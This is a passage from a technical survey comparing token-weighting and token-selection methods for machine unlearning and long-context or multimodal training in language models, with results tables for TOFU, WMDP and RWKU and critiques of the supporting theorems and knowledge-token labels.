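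Entropy nevertheless picked out the labelled words better than chance, probably because most other words had even lower entropy. It may also help that long words have several tokens. In "Optometrist", the method puts most weight on "Opt", which determines the profession, and little on the rest of the word. Once unlearning makes "Opt" unlikely, the model rarely generates the remaining tokens.

However, nothing in the method limits the push as the model forgets. If the probability of "Oslo" fell to 0.001 and the nineteen other cities shared the rest, the entropy would rise to 2.95 and the token's weight would rise from 2.33 to 3.30, so the push would grow faster than under gradient ascent. The settings Koh and colleagues chose for the 1-billion-parameter model on the 10% split are consistent with this. The multiplier λ was 0.06 for entropy weighting and 0.10 for gradient ascent, but 5 for weighted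 gradient ascent and 15 for SatImp, both of which use weights that shrink as the model forgets.

The next table shows their results on the 10% split. Forget quality is given as −log₁₀ of the p-value, so a figure below 1.3 counts as success. Utility loss is a percentage. The noun mask here is combined with gradient ascent.

| Method | 1B: forget | 1B: loss | 3B: forget | 3B: loss | 7B: forget | 7B: loss |
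|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.64 | 4.3 | 4.74 | 4.4 | 6.17 | 1.3 |
| Noun mask | 2.75 | 3.5 | 7.22 | 5.0 | 8.36 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 1.03 | 6.6 | 1.11 | 4.3 | 0.33 | 6.3 |
| Weight p^α | 2.31 | 5.4 | 6.51 | 2.6 | 7.22 | 1.7 |
| SatImp | 2.87 | 5.3 | 8.96 | 3.2 | 4.16 | 2.5 |
| Entropy | 0.49 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 3.7 | 2.00 | 1.8 |

Entropy weighting passed on the two smaller models with less utility loss than NPO, the only other method to pass. On the largest model, it failed and NPO passed. Koh and colleagues tuned the softmax temperature in the entropy calculation separately for each model and split, but mostly took the other methods' corresponding constants from earlier work. They also chose the settings using the same scores they report, so extra tuning may explain part of entropy weighting's lead.

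The WMDP comparison used settings that lowered MMLU accuracy from 45% to about 35%. Entropy weighting reduced accuracy from 53.0% to 36.5% on the biology questions and from 35.8% to 29.8% on cybersecurity. Plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 39.8% on biology and 29.8% on cybersecurity. A mask on named entities matched entropy weighting on biology and brought cybersecurity accuracy slightly lower, to 28.6%.

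### Selection and saturation under one protocol

Yüce and colleagues compared most of these methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's 10% split. The extraction gap in the table is the difference in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets. The other columns come from the judge, and the net score is forgetting minus retain loss.

| Method | Extraction gap | Forgetting | Retain loss | Net score |
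|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Unlearning, language models | 0.51 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| Selective Unlearning, frequency tables | 0.56 | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| FUNDIAL, noun mask | 0.71 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 35.4 |
| Entropy weighting | 0.57 | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.70 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| SatImp | 0.70 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 60.7 |

FUNDIAL has the largest extraction gap, but its net score is among the lowest. It evidently suppresses the memorised wording but leaves the model able to express much of the content in other words.

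Weighted gradient ascent does not identify the facts and gives them less weight than other words, yet only SatImp got a higher net score. Both methods use fading weights, while Selective Unlearning and entropy weighting use plain gradient ascent on the tokens they emphasise. This is some evidence that fading weights matter more than good selection, but weighted gradient ascent beat entropy weighting by only two points, and each result comes from a single run.

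SatImp's lead over weighted gradient ascent did not hold on RWKU, where Yüce and colleagues had a different model forget ten public figures. Weighted gradient ascent scored 51.9, SatImp 48.0 and unweighted gradient ascent with a retain loss 45.2. All three removed about four fifths of the targeted knowledge, but they lost 26% to 37% of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, compared with 3% to 17% for the same methods on TOFU with the 8-billion-parameter model. A model learns TOFU's facts about invented people in a short round of fine-tuning, and it may store them more separately than what it learned about real people in pretraining.

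## Scoring tokens by changing the context

Entropy can miss a fact that the model has memorised almost perfectly. Perturbation attribution instead measures what a prediction depends on. It hides or alters part of the context, runs the same model again and records how much each token's probability changes. Without "Mara Veld" in the context, for example, the model can still predict "was born in" but no longer "Oslo".

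### How TokenUnlearn scores a token

Wu and Zhou designed TokenUnlearn mainly for forget sets made of questions and answers. A language-processing tool labels the nouns in the question, and the method hides them. The score of each answer token is

Δ = |log p − log p_hidden|,

where p is the token's probability given the full question and p_hidden its probability with the nouns hidden. Wu and Zhou call this step masking, but it takes words out of the context, which a loss mask does not do. It needs no second model, only one extra forward pass per example.

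TokenUnlearn then rescales Δ and the entropy H to run from 0 to 1 within each answer and scores each token as 0.7Δ + 0.3H. Hard selection applies the unlearning loss only to the highest-scoring 20% of tokens in each answer. The smooth version weights every token in proportion to exp(score / 0.5).

The table applies this to the memorised sentence, with the name as the prompt. We assume that when the name is hidden, the model gives the same probabilities as it did before learning the fact. As in the earlier entropy example, "Oslo" has nineteen alternative cities and each of the other words has one alternative.

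| Token | p | p, name hidden | Δ | Entropy | Combined score | Smooth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| born | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| in | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Oslo | 0.85 | 0.02 | 3.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Hard selection keeps only "Oslo". The smooth weights also favour it, but would favour it much less in a long answer. Because the combined score never exceeds 1, the top token can get at most e², or 7.4, times the weight of the lowest. In an answer with one high-scoring token and 49 that score near zero, the top token would get only 13% of the total weight.

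Δ works best for such deeply memorised facts. If the model gave "Oslo" a probability of 0.99, Δ would be 3.90. Wu and Zhou include entropy for facts that the model has learned only weakly, because hiding the name then changes little.

TokenUnlearn recomputes the scores for every batch with the current model. As unlearning lowers the probability of "Oslo" towards 0.02, Δ falls towards zero and the method shifts to other tokens. But because Δ is an absolute value, it would climb back to 3.00 if the probability of "Oslo" dropped to 0.001 while its probability without the name stayed at 0.02. The method would then again penalise a fact the model had already forgotten.

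### Results on TOFU and WMDP

Wu and Zhou added their token weights to gradient ascent, weighted gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The table gives extraction strength for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% split. Before unlearning, the score was 0.84 on the retain set and 0.81 on the forget set.

| Loss | Retain: all tokens | Retain: hard | Retain: smooth | Forget: all tokens | Forget: hard | Forget: smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
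| Gradient ascent | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| RMU | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Hard selection improved both scores for every loss. It improved retention a lot for plain gradient ascent but only a little for weighted gradient ascent, which already scored 0.64 on retention without selection. A weight that shrinks as the model forgets therefore protected the retain set about as well as choosing tokens did, and combining the two added 0.04. On the smallest model, the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, selection prevented little of the damage from gradient ascent. Model utility fell from 0.53 before unlearning to 0.33 without selection and 0.35 with it.

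Wu and Zhou suggest that larger models may benefit more from selection. With weighted gradient ascent, selection raised the retain score by 5.7% on Phi-1.5 and by 19.0% on Qwen-3-8B. But the same calculation gives an increase of 5.8% for Llama-2-7B, which is about five times the size of Phi-1.5. Only the Qwen result supports the trend, and Wu and Zhou caution that the three models differ in more than size.

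The comparison has no random mask, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens. Selection also changes the balance between the two losses. Wu and Zhou write the unlearning loss as a sum over tokens, so keeping a fifth of them shrinks it while the retain term keeps its weight of 0.1. This could explain part of the better retention, though not the better forgetting. The token-level version of NPO also gives each token its own fading weight, which may help by itself, as earlier tests by Wang and colleagues suggest. Some of the baselines may also be weak. RMU has the lowest retain score in the table, yet it became one of the best methods on TOFU when Yüce and colleagues tuned every method with equal care.

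The gains were smaller on WMDP, whose forget texts are documents on hazardous subjects. On these documents, TokenUnlearn hides noun phrases in the passage itself and scores the tokens that follow. Across the four losses and two models, hard selection lowered accuracy on the biology questions by a further 0.1 to 2.1 points and left MMLU scores 0.6 to 4.8 points higher. The table shows NPO, which had the lowest biology scores under hard selection.

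| Model | Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Before unlearning | 64.1 | 46.3 | 57.9 |
| | NPO, all tokens | 34.7 | 25.5 | 54.8 |
| | NPO, hard selection | 32.8 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Before unlearning | 75.9 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| | NPO, all tokens | 42.6 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| | NPO, hard selection | 40.8 | 25.4 | 61.6 |

In biology, Qwen still had almost a third of its original advantage over guessing. Smooth weights sometimes did worse than no weights. With gradient ascent on Llama, for example, biology accuracy was 43.3% with smooth weights and 42.2% with the unweighted loss.

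The difference between the benchmarks may come from their texts. A TOFU question names one author, and hiding the name removes the cue to everything the answer says about that person. The terms in a technical passage help predict one another, so hiding the nouns probably disturbs many predictions at once and separates the tokens less clearly.

Wu and Zhou also varied the share of tokens selected, using weighted gradient ascent on TOFU. Selecting 20% gave the highest retain score and the lowest forget score. At 10%, the model kept more of the targeted facts, and at 60%, the retain score fell to about 0.63 and the forget score rose to about 0.13. The paper identifies the model as Llama-2-7B in the text but as Qwen-3-8B in the figure caption. If it was Llama, selecting 60% of tokens did no better than using all of them. The best share probably depends on how densely the answers state facts,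 since the method selects the same fraction of tokens from an answer that lists three dates as from one that gives a single name.

The share of entropy in the combined score mattered less. For shares from 10% to 60%, the retain score stayed between 0.65 and 0.69, and forgetting was slightly better at 30% to 40%. The experiment didn't include 0% or 100%, so it doesn't show how well either signal works alone.

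### The signal-to-noise theorem

Wu and Zhou support token selection with a theorem. They suppose that changing the parameters along certain directions, which form a subspace U, removes the targeted knowledge. The part of an update in U is signal, and the part at right angles to U is noise that may damage other abilities, with both measured as squared lengths. The crucial assumption is that the average gradient of every knowledge token lies in U, while that of every other token lies at right angles to it.

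With token weights w, the expected noise is then at most

(1 + ρ(T − 1)) · (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + w_T²σ_T²),

where T is the number of tokens, σᵢ² is the expected noise from token i, and ρ limits how strongly the noise of different tokens is correlated. A weight of 0 on every fluency token removes those terms and leaves the average signal as it was. If all tokens are equally noisy and k of them are knowledge tokens, the ratio of signal to noise improves by a factor of T/k. For "was born in Oslo", that is a factor of four.

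The proof gets this factor by dividing one upper bound by another. This is valid when the noise of different tokens is uncorrelated, because the bound is then exact. If the noise of the fluency tokens partly cancels, the ordinary update is less noisy than its bound, so selection helps less.

A larger problem is that the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. If knowledge tokens affect only the directions that remove knowledge, and fluency tokens affect only the others, then dropping the fluency tokens must help. But in the earlier example, the push towards "1907" also affected neighbouring years. A penalty on "Oslo" may likewise affect other people's birthplaces, in which case even perfect selection would cause damage outside the target. The theorem shows how much selection would help if the two kinds of gradient were separate, but provides no evidence that they are.

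It also does not establish that Δ finds the right tokens. Wu and Zhou argue in a proof sketch that a token whose prediction depends on the hidden nouns also has a gradient in U. But the sketch assumes this link between a prediction's dependence on the model's input and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

### Hiding distant text

Researchers had already used this kind of score to train models on long documents, where most words are predictable from the last few paragraphs. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a token's log-probability given all the preceding text with its log-probability given only a shorter stretch, usually the last 4,096 tokens. A large difference means the model needs distant text to predict the token.

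They checked the score on LongEval, which tests whether a model can find a number in one line of a long document. The answers follow a fixed template, so the researchers knew which tokens held the number. The difference alone separated these tokens from the rest of the answer with 85.6% accuracy. Most of its errors were on tokens that were hard to predict even with the full text. Excluding those tokens raised accuracy to 98.2%.

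Their training loss, LongCE, multiplies each token's loss by

w = min(p_long / p_short, 5).

A token that the model predicts equally well in both contexts gets a weight of about 1. "Oslo" would get the maximum weight of 5 if the name appeared only in the distant text, because 0.85 / 0.02 is 42.5, which is above that limit. Both probabilities come from the model being trained, so LongCE can emphasise only the uses of distant text that the model has already begun to learn.

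The second set of predictions adds about 80% to the computation, so 100 steps of LongCE take about as much computation as 180 ordinary steps. The table therefore compares 100 steps of LongCE with 200 ordinary steps for Llama-2-7B. PI and EABF are two ways of adapting a model's position encoding to longer texts. LongBench and RULER are broader tests of long-context ability.

| Training text and method | Loss | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
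|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, EABF | Ordinary | 26.9 | 24 | 42.7 |
| | LongCE | 27.2 | 46 | 48.3 |
| Books, PI | Ordinary | 25.4 | 26 | 35.7 |
| | LongCE | 25.0 | 44 | 34.4 |
| Scientific papers, EABF | Ordinary | 23.8 | 14 | 51.9 |
| | LongCE | 24.0 | 18 | 54.8 |

The clearest gains are on LongEval, which tests copying an item from far back in the text. On LongBench, which has more varied tasks, the two losses give nearly the same results with similar compute.

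Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, found smaller gains when they extended Llama-3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of context. They used the absolute difference, as TokenUnlearn does. When they used the original 8,000-token model as the short-context scorer and kept 40% of tokens, RULER rose from 89.9 to 90.4 and LongBench from 44.4 to 45.1. When the model in training scored its own tokens and they kept 20%, LongBench reached 46.5, but MMLU fell from 63.4 to 60.2. In this second version, the first 8,000 tokens of every document have the same context in both passes, so they score zero and the model never trains on them.

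One of their comparisons comes close to a random control. They tried a rule that gave 85% to 95% of tokens a score of zero, then added random tokens until 40% of all tokens were selected. Although most of the selected tokens were therefore random, the trained model averaged 66.3 over MMLU, LongBench and RULER, compared with 66.4 for the best rule for scoring tokens and 65.9 for ordinary training. Much of the small improvement evidently did not require choosing every token accurately.

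Few tokens in ordinary documents need distant text. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) classifies 1.42% of tokens in 10,000 long documents as depending on distant text and 25.20% as easier to predict from local text alone. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first group includes only tokens whose log-probability improved by more than 2, while the second includes tokens with any improvement.

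### Altering the image

Perturbation can also find the tokens that depend on a picture, as in the reinforcement learning experiments by Jin and colleagues described earlier. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, run the model once with the true image and once with a damaged version. They score each position by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions,

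Σ p_v log(p_v / q_v),

where p_v and q_v are the probabilities of vocabulary item v with the true and the damaged image. This measures the shift in the whole prediction, while TokenUnlearn's Δ looks only at the token that actually came next.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the highest-scoring 40% of tokens in each answer and compared this with other ways of choosing tokens. The figures are average accuracies over eight benchmarks.

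| Tokens used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 55.0 |
| Random 40% | 54.8 |
| 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7 |
| 20% with the highest entropy | 56.0 |
| 40% most dependent on the image | 57.1 |

The score passed this control, which the TokenUnlearn experiments lack. The mask did not enlarge the training steps either, because the loss was divided by the full length of the answer. Giving more weight to answers that, as a whole, depended on the image raised the average to 57.5. The full method improved on ordinary training by 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

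Huang and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem that training on a fraction k of tokens multiplies the variance of the gradient by about k, apart from a factor for the weighting of whole answers. But the formula doesn't depend on which tokens are kept, so it predicts the same reduction in variance for a random 40% of tokens, and training on those brought no improvement. The gain must therefore come from the choice of tokens.

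The scores are concentrated in a few tokens. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) applied a similar measure to answers about geometry problems and found that 3.2% of the reasoning tokens carried 74.1% of the total. Training on only those tokens would probably be a mistake. Huang and colleagues got their best results with around 40% of tokens, and they attribute the worse results at lower shares to the model having too little to learn from. In one of their examples, the top 40% included "circumference" and the angle "25", but also "Since" and "Therefore". A connecting word can depend on the picture because the picture determines which step of the proof comes next.

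Later methods alter the image in different ways. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) removes it entirely, while *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) hides 60% of its patches and combines the resulting score with entropy. *PEAR* (2026) also combines an image score with entropy, and compresses very large image scores with a logarithm so that a few tokens don't dominate.

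### Copied names and split words

When a model is trained to read long documents or pictures, the goal is to find the tokens that depend on the context. In unlearning, context dependence is only a proxy for finding the tokens that express the fact to be removed, and a token that depends on the context may not express that fact.

Suppose the forget set contains the question "Where was Mara Veld born?" and the full answer "Mara Veld was born in Oslo". With the question visible, the model copies the name and might give "Mara" a probability of 0.90. With the name hidden, the probability might fall to 0.001, which gives a Δ of 6.80. "Veld" would score high for the same reason. Both tokens only repeat the question and add no information about her.

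The copied name also lowers the score of the fact that follows it. TokenUnlearn removes nouns from the question but leaves the earlier words of the answer in place, so the model has already read "Mara Veld was born in" when it predicts "Oslo" and no longer needs the question. If removing the nouns lowered the probability of "Oslo" only from 0.85 to 0.80, its Δ would be 0.06. The top 20% of these six tokens would then be one or both halves of the name, and training would discourage the model from copying a name it had just been given.

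TOFU answers often repeat the author's name, so this may be common. But it can't fully explain the results, because extraction strength on the forget set fell to 0.07, which requires the model to fail even when given most of an answer. The entropy term may have selected some of the facts, and the selection can also shift to later tokens in the answer as the name becomes less likely. Yüce and colleagues did not include TokenUnlearn's question-hiding score when they compared token scores with labels of the facts.

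Hiding the name in the answer too would restore the score of "Oslo", but the copied name would still score high in its own position. Ignoring words that appear in the question would remove most of these copies, but it would also miss an answer that appears in the question, as when someone asks whether she was born in Oslo or Bergen.

The reverse problem arises when a fact spans two tokens. If the birthplace were Stavanger, split into "Stav" and "anger", hiding the person's name would make "Stav" much less likely. The model would still predict "anger" with near certainty because "Stav" comes just before it, so "anger" would score close to zero even though it is half of the city's name.

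Helm and colleagues give an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which Melquíades reappears after about 10,000 tokens. The model splits his name into four tokens. With the shorter context, the loss was 1.08 higher on "Mel" and 0.61 higher on "qu", but it changed by 0.01 or less on each of the last two tokens.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, measured both effects in six books with three models. When they doubled the context length, nouns and adjectives benefited most, and in nearly every word class the first token of a word benefited more than the later ones. The gains also correlated with how often the added text repeated the same five-token phrase, with coefficients between 0.31 and 0.53. Much of the benefit of distant text thus comes from repetition, which a perturbation score doesn't distinguish from knowledge.

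As with "Opt" in the earlier example, making the first piece of a word unlikely is usually enough. A low score matters more when a later token adds its own information. If an answer says that someone's mother was an optometrist and their father was an optometrist too, the second "optometrist" would score low because it is easy to predict from the first, even though it states a separate fact.

Hiding nouns also fails when the cue is not a noun. In a conversation about Mara Veld, someone may ask "Where was she born?", which has no nouns to hide. Δ is then zero for every token of the answer, and only entropy is left to score them. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that pronouns and implicit references make their scores less precise.

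### Dependence on context and stored knowledge

A high Δ shows that the hidden words helped the model predict a token, but not whether the model copied the answer from the context or recalled it from its parameters. Suppose a text opens with "Mara Veld of Oslo" and later mentions that she was born in Oslo. Hiding the opening lowers the probability of the second "Oslo" even for a model that was not trained on any text about her. Hiding only her name can cause the same drop in a model that has memorised her birthplace. Unlearning has a stored fact to remove only in the second case.

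A second model that never trained on Mara Veld could separate "Oslo" from the copied name. It gives "Oslo" a probability of about 0.02 with or without her name, so the Δ for "Oslo" is zero. It copies her name from the question as readily as the memorised model does, so the name's Δ is large in both. Subtracting the second model's Δ from the memorised model's would leave "Oslo" with a high score and the copied name with a low one. However, this would require a reference model, which TokenUnlearn was meant to avoid.

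A score can identify exactly the right word without showing where the network stores the fact. A penalty on "Oslo" after one question may teach the model to avoid that answer while leaving intact whatever connects Mara Veld with the city. Researchers can detect this with a relearning test, in which they briefly train the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set or on related text, then check whether the other facts return. Wu and Zhou did not run this test, and they warn that concentrating the penalty on a few tokens may leave traces that relearning could recover.

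## Learned token weights, and how well each score finds the knowledge

All the scores so far follow a rule researchers chose in advance, such as excess loss or entropy. A model can also learn token weights by adjusting them until a training step that uses them has the desired effect. This comes closer to the direct test of training with and without a token's loss.

### Weights that prepare a model for questions

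Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, tried to keep a model's knowledge current by fine-tuning it on a stream of new documents. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly improved its answers to questions about those documents, even with a well-chosen learning rate. They suspected that unimportant tokens were outweighing the factual ones in training. In their example, a sentence names Rishi Sunak as the UK prime minister and the next one begins with "Reports". An outdated model may assign "Rishi" a fairly high probability, because Sunak was already a well-known politician. "Reports" always gets a low probability, because so many words can begin a sentence, so the unimportant word has the larger loss.

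Their method, CaMeLS, uses a small language model, the weighting model, to give each token in a document a weight. Its training data are documents paired with questions and answers. A second small model takes one gradient step on the weighted loss of a document,

θ′ = θ − α∇(w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ),

where θ stands for its parameters before the step, θ′ for those after it, and α for the learning rate. The updated model then answers the question. The weighting model's own loss is the updated model's loss on the correct answer, plus a penalty for changed predictions on unrelated web text. Because θ′ depends on the weights, the gradient runs back through the step and shows how a different weight on each token would have changed the result. For the question "Where was Mara Veld born?", a larger weight on "Oslo" should help, while a larger weight on "was" would mainly disturb other text. In practice,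 CaMeLS takes six such steps in a row on different documents, so the weights must also protect what the earlier steps taught.

After this training, the weighting model needs only the documents, and it adds little more than 1% to the time per document. CaMeLS beat ordinary fine-tuning on three collections of news and Wikipedia text. It also beat both training only on salient spans, such as names and dates, and weighting words by rarity. The same weights worked for GPT-J, which has over 70 times as many parameters as the model CaMeLS used to learn them. This suggests that which tokens are worth learning depends more on the text than on the model.

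Most of the weights were close to one of two values, and the high weights fell mainly on proper nouns and numbers. When Hu and colleagues rounded every weight to the nearer value, performance dropped only slightly, so a loss mask would do nearly as well. When they gave each token the average weight for its part of speech, the benefit disappeared. Evidently a name matters in some places and not in others, but a noun mask weights every name the same.

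The main drawback is that training the weighting model requires questions and answers. These also determine what counts as important, so a model trained on questions about birthplaces might learn to ignore dates.

### Conflict with the retain set

Yüce and colleagues learn token weights for unlearning without questions or labels. Their method, alternating token-weighted unlearning (ATWU), defines a knowledge token as one that can be made unlikely with little harm to other texts, which is also the usual reason for selecting tokens. For example, making "Oslo" unlikely after Mara Veld's name should do little harm, while making "was" unlikely should do more.

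Let R(θ) be the total loss on the retain set and R* its lowest possible value. Let fᵢ(θ) be the forget loss of token i, which training lowers in order to suppress the token, and f_min the lowest value that a forget loss can take. The retain conflict of a set A of tokens is

κ(A) = min over θ of [R(θ) − R* + Σ (fᵢ(θ) − f_min)],

where the sum runs over the tokens in A. R(θ) − R* measures the damage to the retain set, and the sum measures how far the tokens are from full suppression. The conflict is near zero if some setting of the parameters suppresses all the tokens in A and leaves the retain set unharmed.

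A model trained only on the retain set shows why "Oslo" should have a low conflict. It does as well as possible on the retain set while giving "Oslo" a probability of only about 0.02, because its training data doesn't mention Mara Veld. The same model gives "was" a probability of 0.93, because it has learned the grammar from sentences about other people. Suppressing "was" therefore conflicts with training on those sentences.

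However, the definition covers every possible setting of the parameters. A large network might be able to predict "was" after every name except Mara Veld's, in which case the conflict of "was" would also be close to zero. The result also depends on what the retain set contains. If it held only biographies, a technical term used in both harmless and hazardous biology would have little conflict, and ATWU would treat it as knowledge to remove.

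### The recovery theorem

Computing the conflict of each token separately would take a full training run per token. Yüce and colleagues therefore choose the tokens and train the model together, by minimising

L(θ, z) = R(θ) + Σ zᵢfᵢ(θ).

Each zᵢ is 1 if the method selects token i and 0 if it doesn't. The method must select a fixed share ρ of the N tokens in the forget set, so Σ zᵢ = ρN. Without this constraint, the best solution could be to select every token or none.

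The theorem assumes that the forget set divides into knowledge tokens, which together have a conflict of at most ε, and fluency tokens, each of which alone has a conflict of at least ε + δ for some positive δ. If the budget doesn't exceed the number of knowledge tokens, every global minimum of L selects only knowledge tokens. If the budget equals that number, the minimum selects all of them.

The proof is short. For a given selection A, the lowest loss that any model can reach is

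R* + ρN·f_min + κ(A).

Only the conflict, κ(A), depends on which tokens are selected, so the best selection has the least conflict. A selection of only knowledge tokens has a conflict of at most ε. Adding tokens never lowers the conflict, so a selection with even one fluency token has a conflict of at least ε + δ and can't be the best.

The assumption already implies most of the conclusion. It excludes words that are hard to classify, such as "born", and networks that can learn exceptions to their grammar. The budget also matters, because a budget of two tokens for "was born in Oslo" would force the method to add a fluency token. Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that real language may divide this way only approximately, and that users have to guess the right budget.

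### How ATWU trains its scorer

ATWU doesn't learn a separate weight for each token. It computes a score between 0 and 1 from the model's hidden state, the vector that the network holds at that position:

g = σ(w · h).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a learned vector, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w starts at zero, so every token begins with a score of 0.5. One penalty pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, and another pulls their average towards ρ. Yüce and colleagues prove that strong enough penalties recover the original selection problem, but only if every token has its own free weight.

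The theorem assumes a forget loss with a lower bound. ATWU starts from p^β · log p, which combines gradient ascent with a saturation weight and has its minimum at p = e^(−1/β). Tuning on TOFU gave β = 7, which puts the minimum at 0.87, so "Oslo" at 0.85 would already count as forgotten. The models in the experiments forgot far more than that, so the training code probably treats p^β as a fixed weight, as weighted gradient ascent does. The push to lower p then fades without reversing, but it is no longer the gradient of the bounded loss in the theorem.

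ATWU's final version also puts the score into the exponent, so the forget loss becomes g · p^(βg) · log p. Yüce and colleagues say this smooths the updates for tokens with uncertain scores. It also makes their weights fade more slowly. A token with a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.10 gets about 3,000 times the weight it would get with the plain exponent β.

Training alternates between five steps on the model with the scorer fixed and one step on the scorer with the model fixed. The retain loss doesn't depend on the scorer, so the scorer can detect a conflict only through the changes earlier steps made to the model.

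The scorer's training schedule strongly affects the net score (forgetting minus retain loss). In an earlier version of the code, whose net scores were about ten points lower, updating the scorer every five model steps gave 66.6, every ten steps 63.4, and every step only 31.1. A scorer trained on the original model and then frozen gave 26.1, but a finished scorer from a previous ATWU run, frozen and reused on a fresh copy of the model, gave 71.6. The scorer apparently has to be trained on a model while it is forgetting, because the original model predicts both facts and grammar with near certainty, which leaves little difference between them for the scorer to learn from.

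### Results on TOFU and RWKU

On TOFU's 10% split, ATWU had a net score of 91.7 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing 95.2% of the targeted knowledge and 3.5% of the rest. Yüce and colleagues name RMU as the runner-up with 85.9, although JensUn scored 88.3. JensUn trains on a bounded measure of the difference between two predictions. Its model had become very repetitive, with a win rate of only 11% against the original model on general instructions.

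On RWKU's ten public figures, ATWU scored 58.7 and weighted gradient ascent came second with 51.9. Even with ATWU, the model lost 22.7% of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

ATWU did worse on small forget sets. On TOFU's 1% split with the 1-billion-parameter model, it scored 29.5, compared with 31.1 for SatImp and 72.2 for a version of DPO that trains the model to prefer a substitute answer. Yüce and colleagues attribute ATWU's result to the scorer having few examples and updates to learn from.

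Adding the learned scores to other losses also helped. On RWKU, this raised NPO from 8.5 to 18.9 and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that uses no reference model, from 22.1 to 37.8. Both remained well below weighted gradient ascent, which selects no tokens.

### Who labels the knowledge tokens

Checking a score directly requires labels that mark the knowledge tokens. There are two main sets of these labels for TOFU, and they follow different rules.

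*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* had ChatGPT-4o read each question and answer and list the words that exactly answer the question, for an unlearning method called Targeted Information Forgetting. An author's name counts only if the question asks for it, and "father" and "mother" don't count when the question is about the parents' occupations. In three runs on the 1% split, the lists had a Jaccard index (the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.87 to 0.91. This shows that ChatGPT labels consistently, but it could make the same mistake every time.

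The researchers also tried DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. They hid each word of an answer in turn and had DistilBERT guess it. Words it guessed correctly counted as general, and all others counted as unwanted. This method would mark "Oslo" as unwanted, but also any unusual word choice. ChatGPT's labels led to better unlearning on TOFU than DistilBERT's did. The researchers used only DistilBERT for whole novels, which were too long for ChatGPT.

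Yang and colleagues made the other set by hand. Four members of the team reviewed each item, and a label counted if at least half agreed. For an answer about an author's parents, they marked "mother" and "father" as well as the two occupations, which breaks ChatGPT's rule. For an answer that describes an author as a role model for diverse authors and leaders, they marked "diverse authors" and "leaders" but not "role model", although someone else might well have done the opposite.

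### How well the scores match the labels

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random knowledge token above a random fluency token. In "was born in Oslo", this means comparing "Oslo" with each of the other three words. The saturation weight p ranks "Oslo" below all three, so its AUROC is 0%. The importance score 1 − p reverses the order, so its AUROC is 100%. But if the model had memorised "Oslo" and gave it a probability of 0.97, 1 − p would rank it above only "in", and the AUROC would be 33%.

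Yüce and colleagues used the labels from Targeted Information Forgetting. Koh and colleagues used the hand labels and then tried a third, automatic set. To make it, they had a model fine-tuned on TOFU answer each question again in one short phrase and used the words of that phrase as the labels. The table shows AUROC in per cent on the 10% split.

| Score | Yüce and colleagues | Koh and colleagues, hand labels | Koh and colleagues, automatic labels |
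|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 33 | 50 or less | 46 |
| Two-model and log-probability scores | 54–63 | – | – |
| Importance | 67–68 | 66 | 54 |
| Noun mask | 67–68 | – | 62 |
| Entropy | 67–68 | 72 or more | 58 |
| ATWU | 75 | – | – |

The importance ranking is essentially the reverse of the saturation ranking, so an AUROC of 33% for saturation implies about 67% for importance. The two results are therefore not independent evidence.

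ATWU has the best result, but still ranks a fluency token above a knowledge token in a quarter of comparisons. The hidden states contain more information than ATWU extracts. When Yüce and colleagues trained the same kind of linear scorer directly on the labels, it separated the tokens well after about a fifth of one pass through the data.

The ranking of the scores depends partly on who labels the knowledge tokens. Entropy clearly beats importance on the hand labels but only matches it on ChatGPT's, where every score is closer to chance. Koh and colleagues found that ChatGPT's labels missed parts of some answers, and they kept the hand labels for their main analysis. They report that entropy was still the best score on ChatGPT's labels, but the noun mask appears to do better by their own figures. It selected 58.4% of the labelled tokens and 33.7% of the others. For a mask, AUROC is (1 + 0.584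 − 0.337) / 2, or 62%, compared with 58% for entropy.

Neither comparison includes Wu and Zhou's perturbation attribution, which probably handles copied names poorly. Comparing its scores with ChatGPT's labels would be a good test of this, because ChatGPT usually labels an author's name repeated from the question as a fluency token.

### Unlearning with the correct labels

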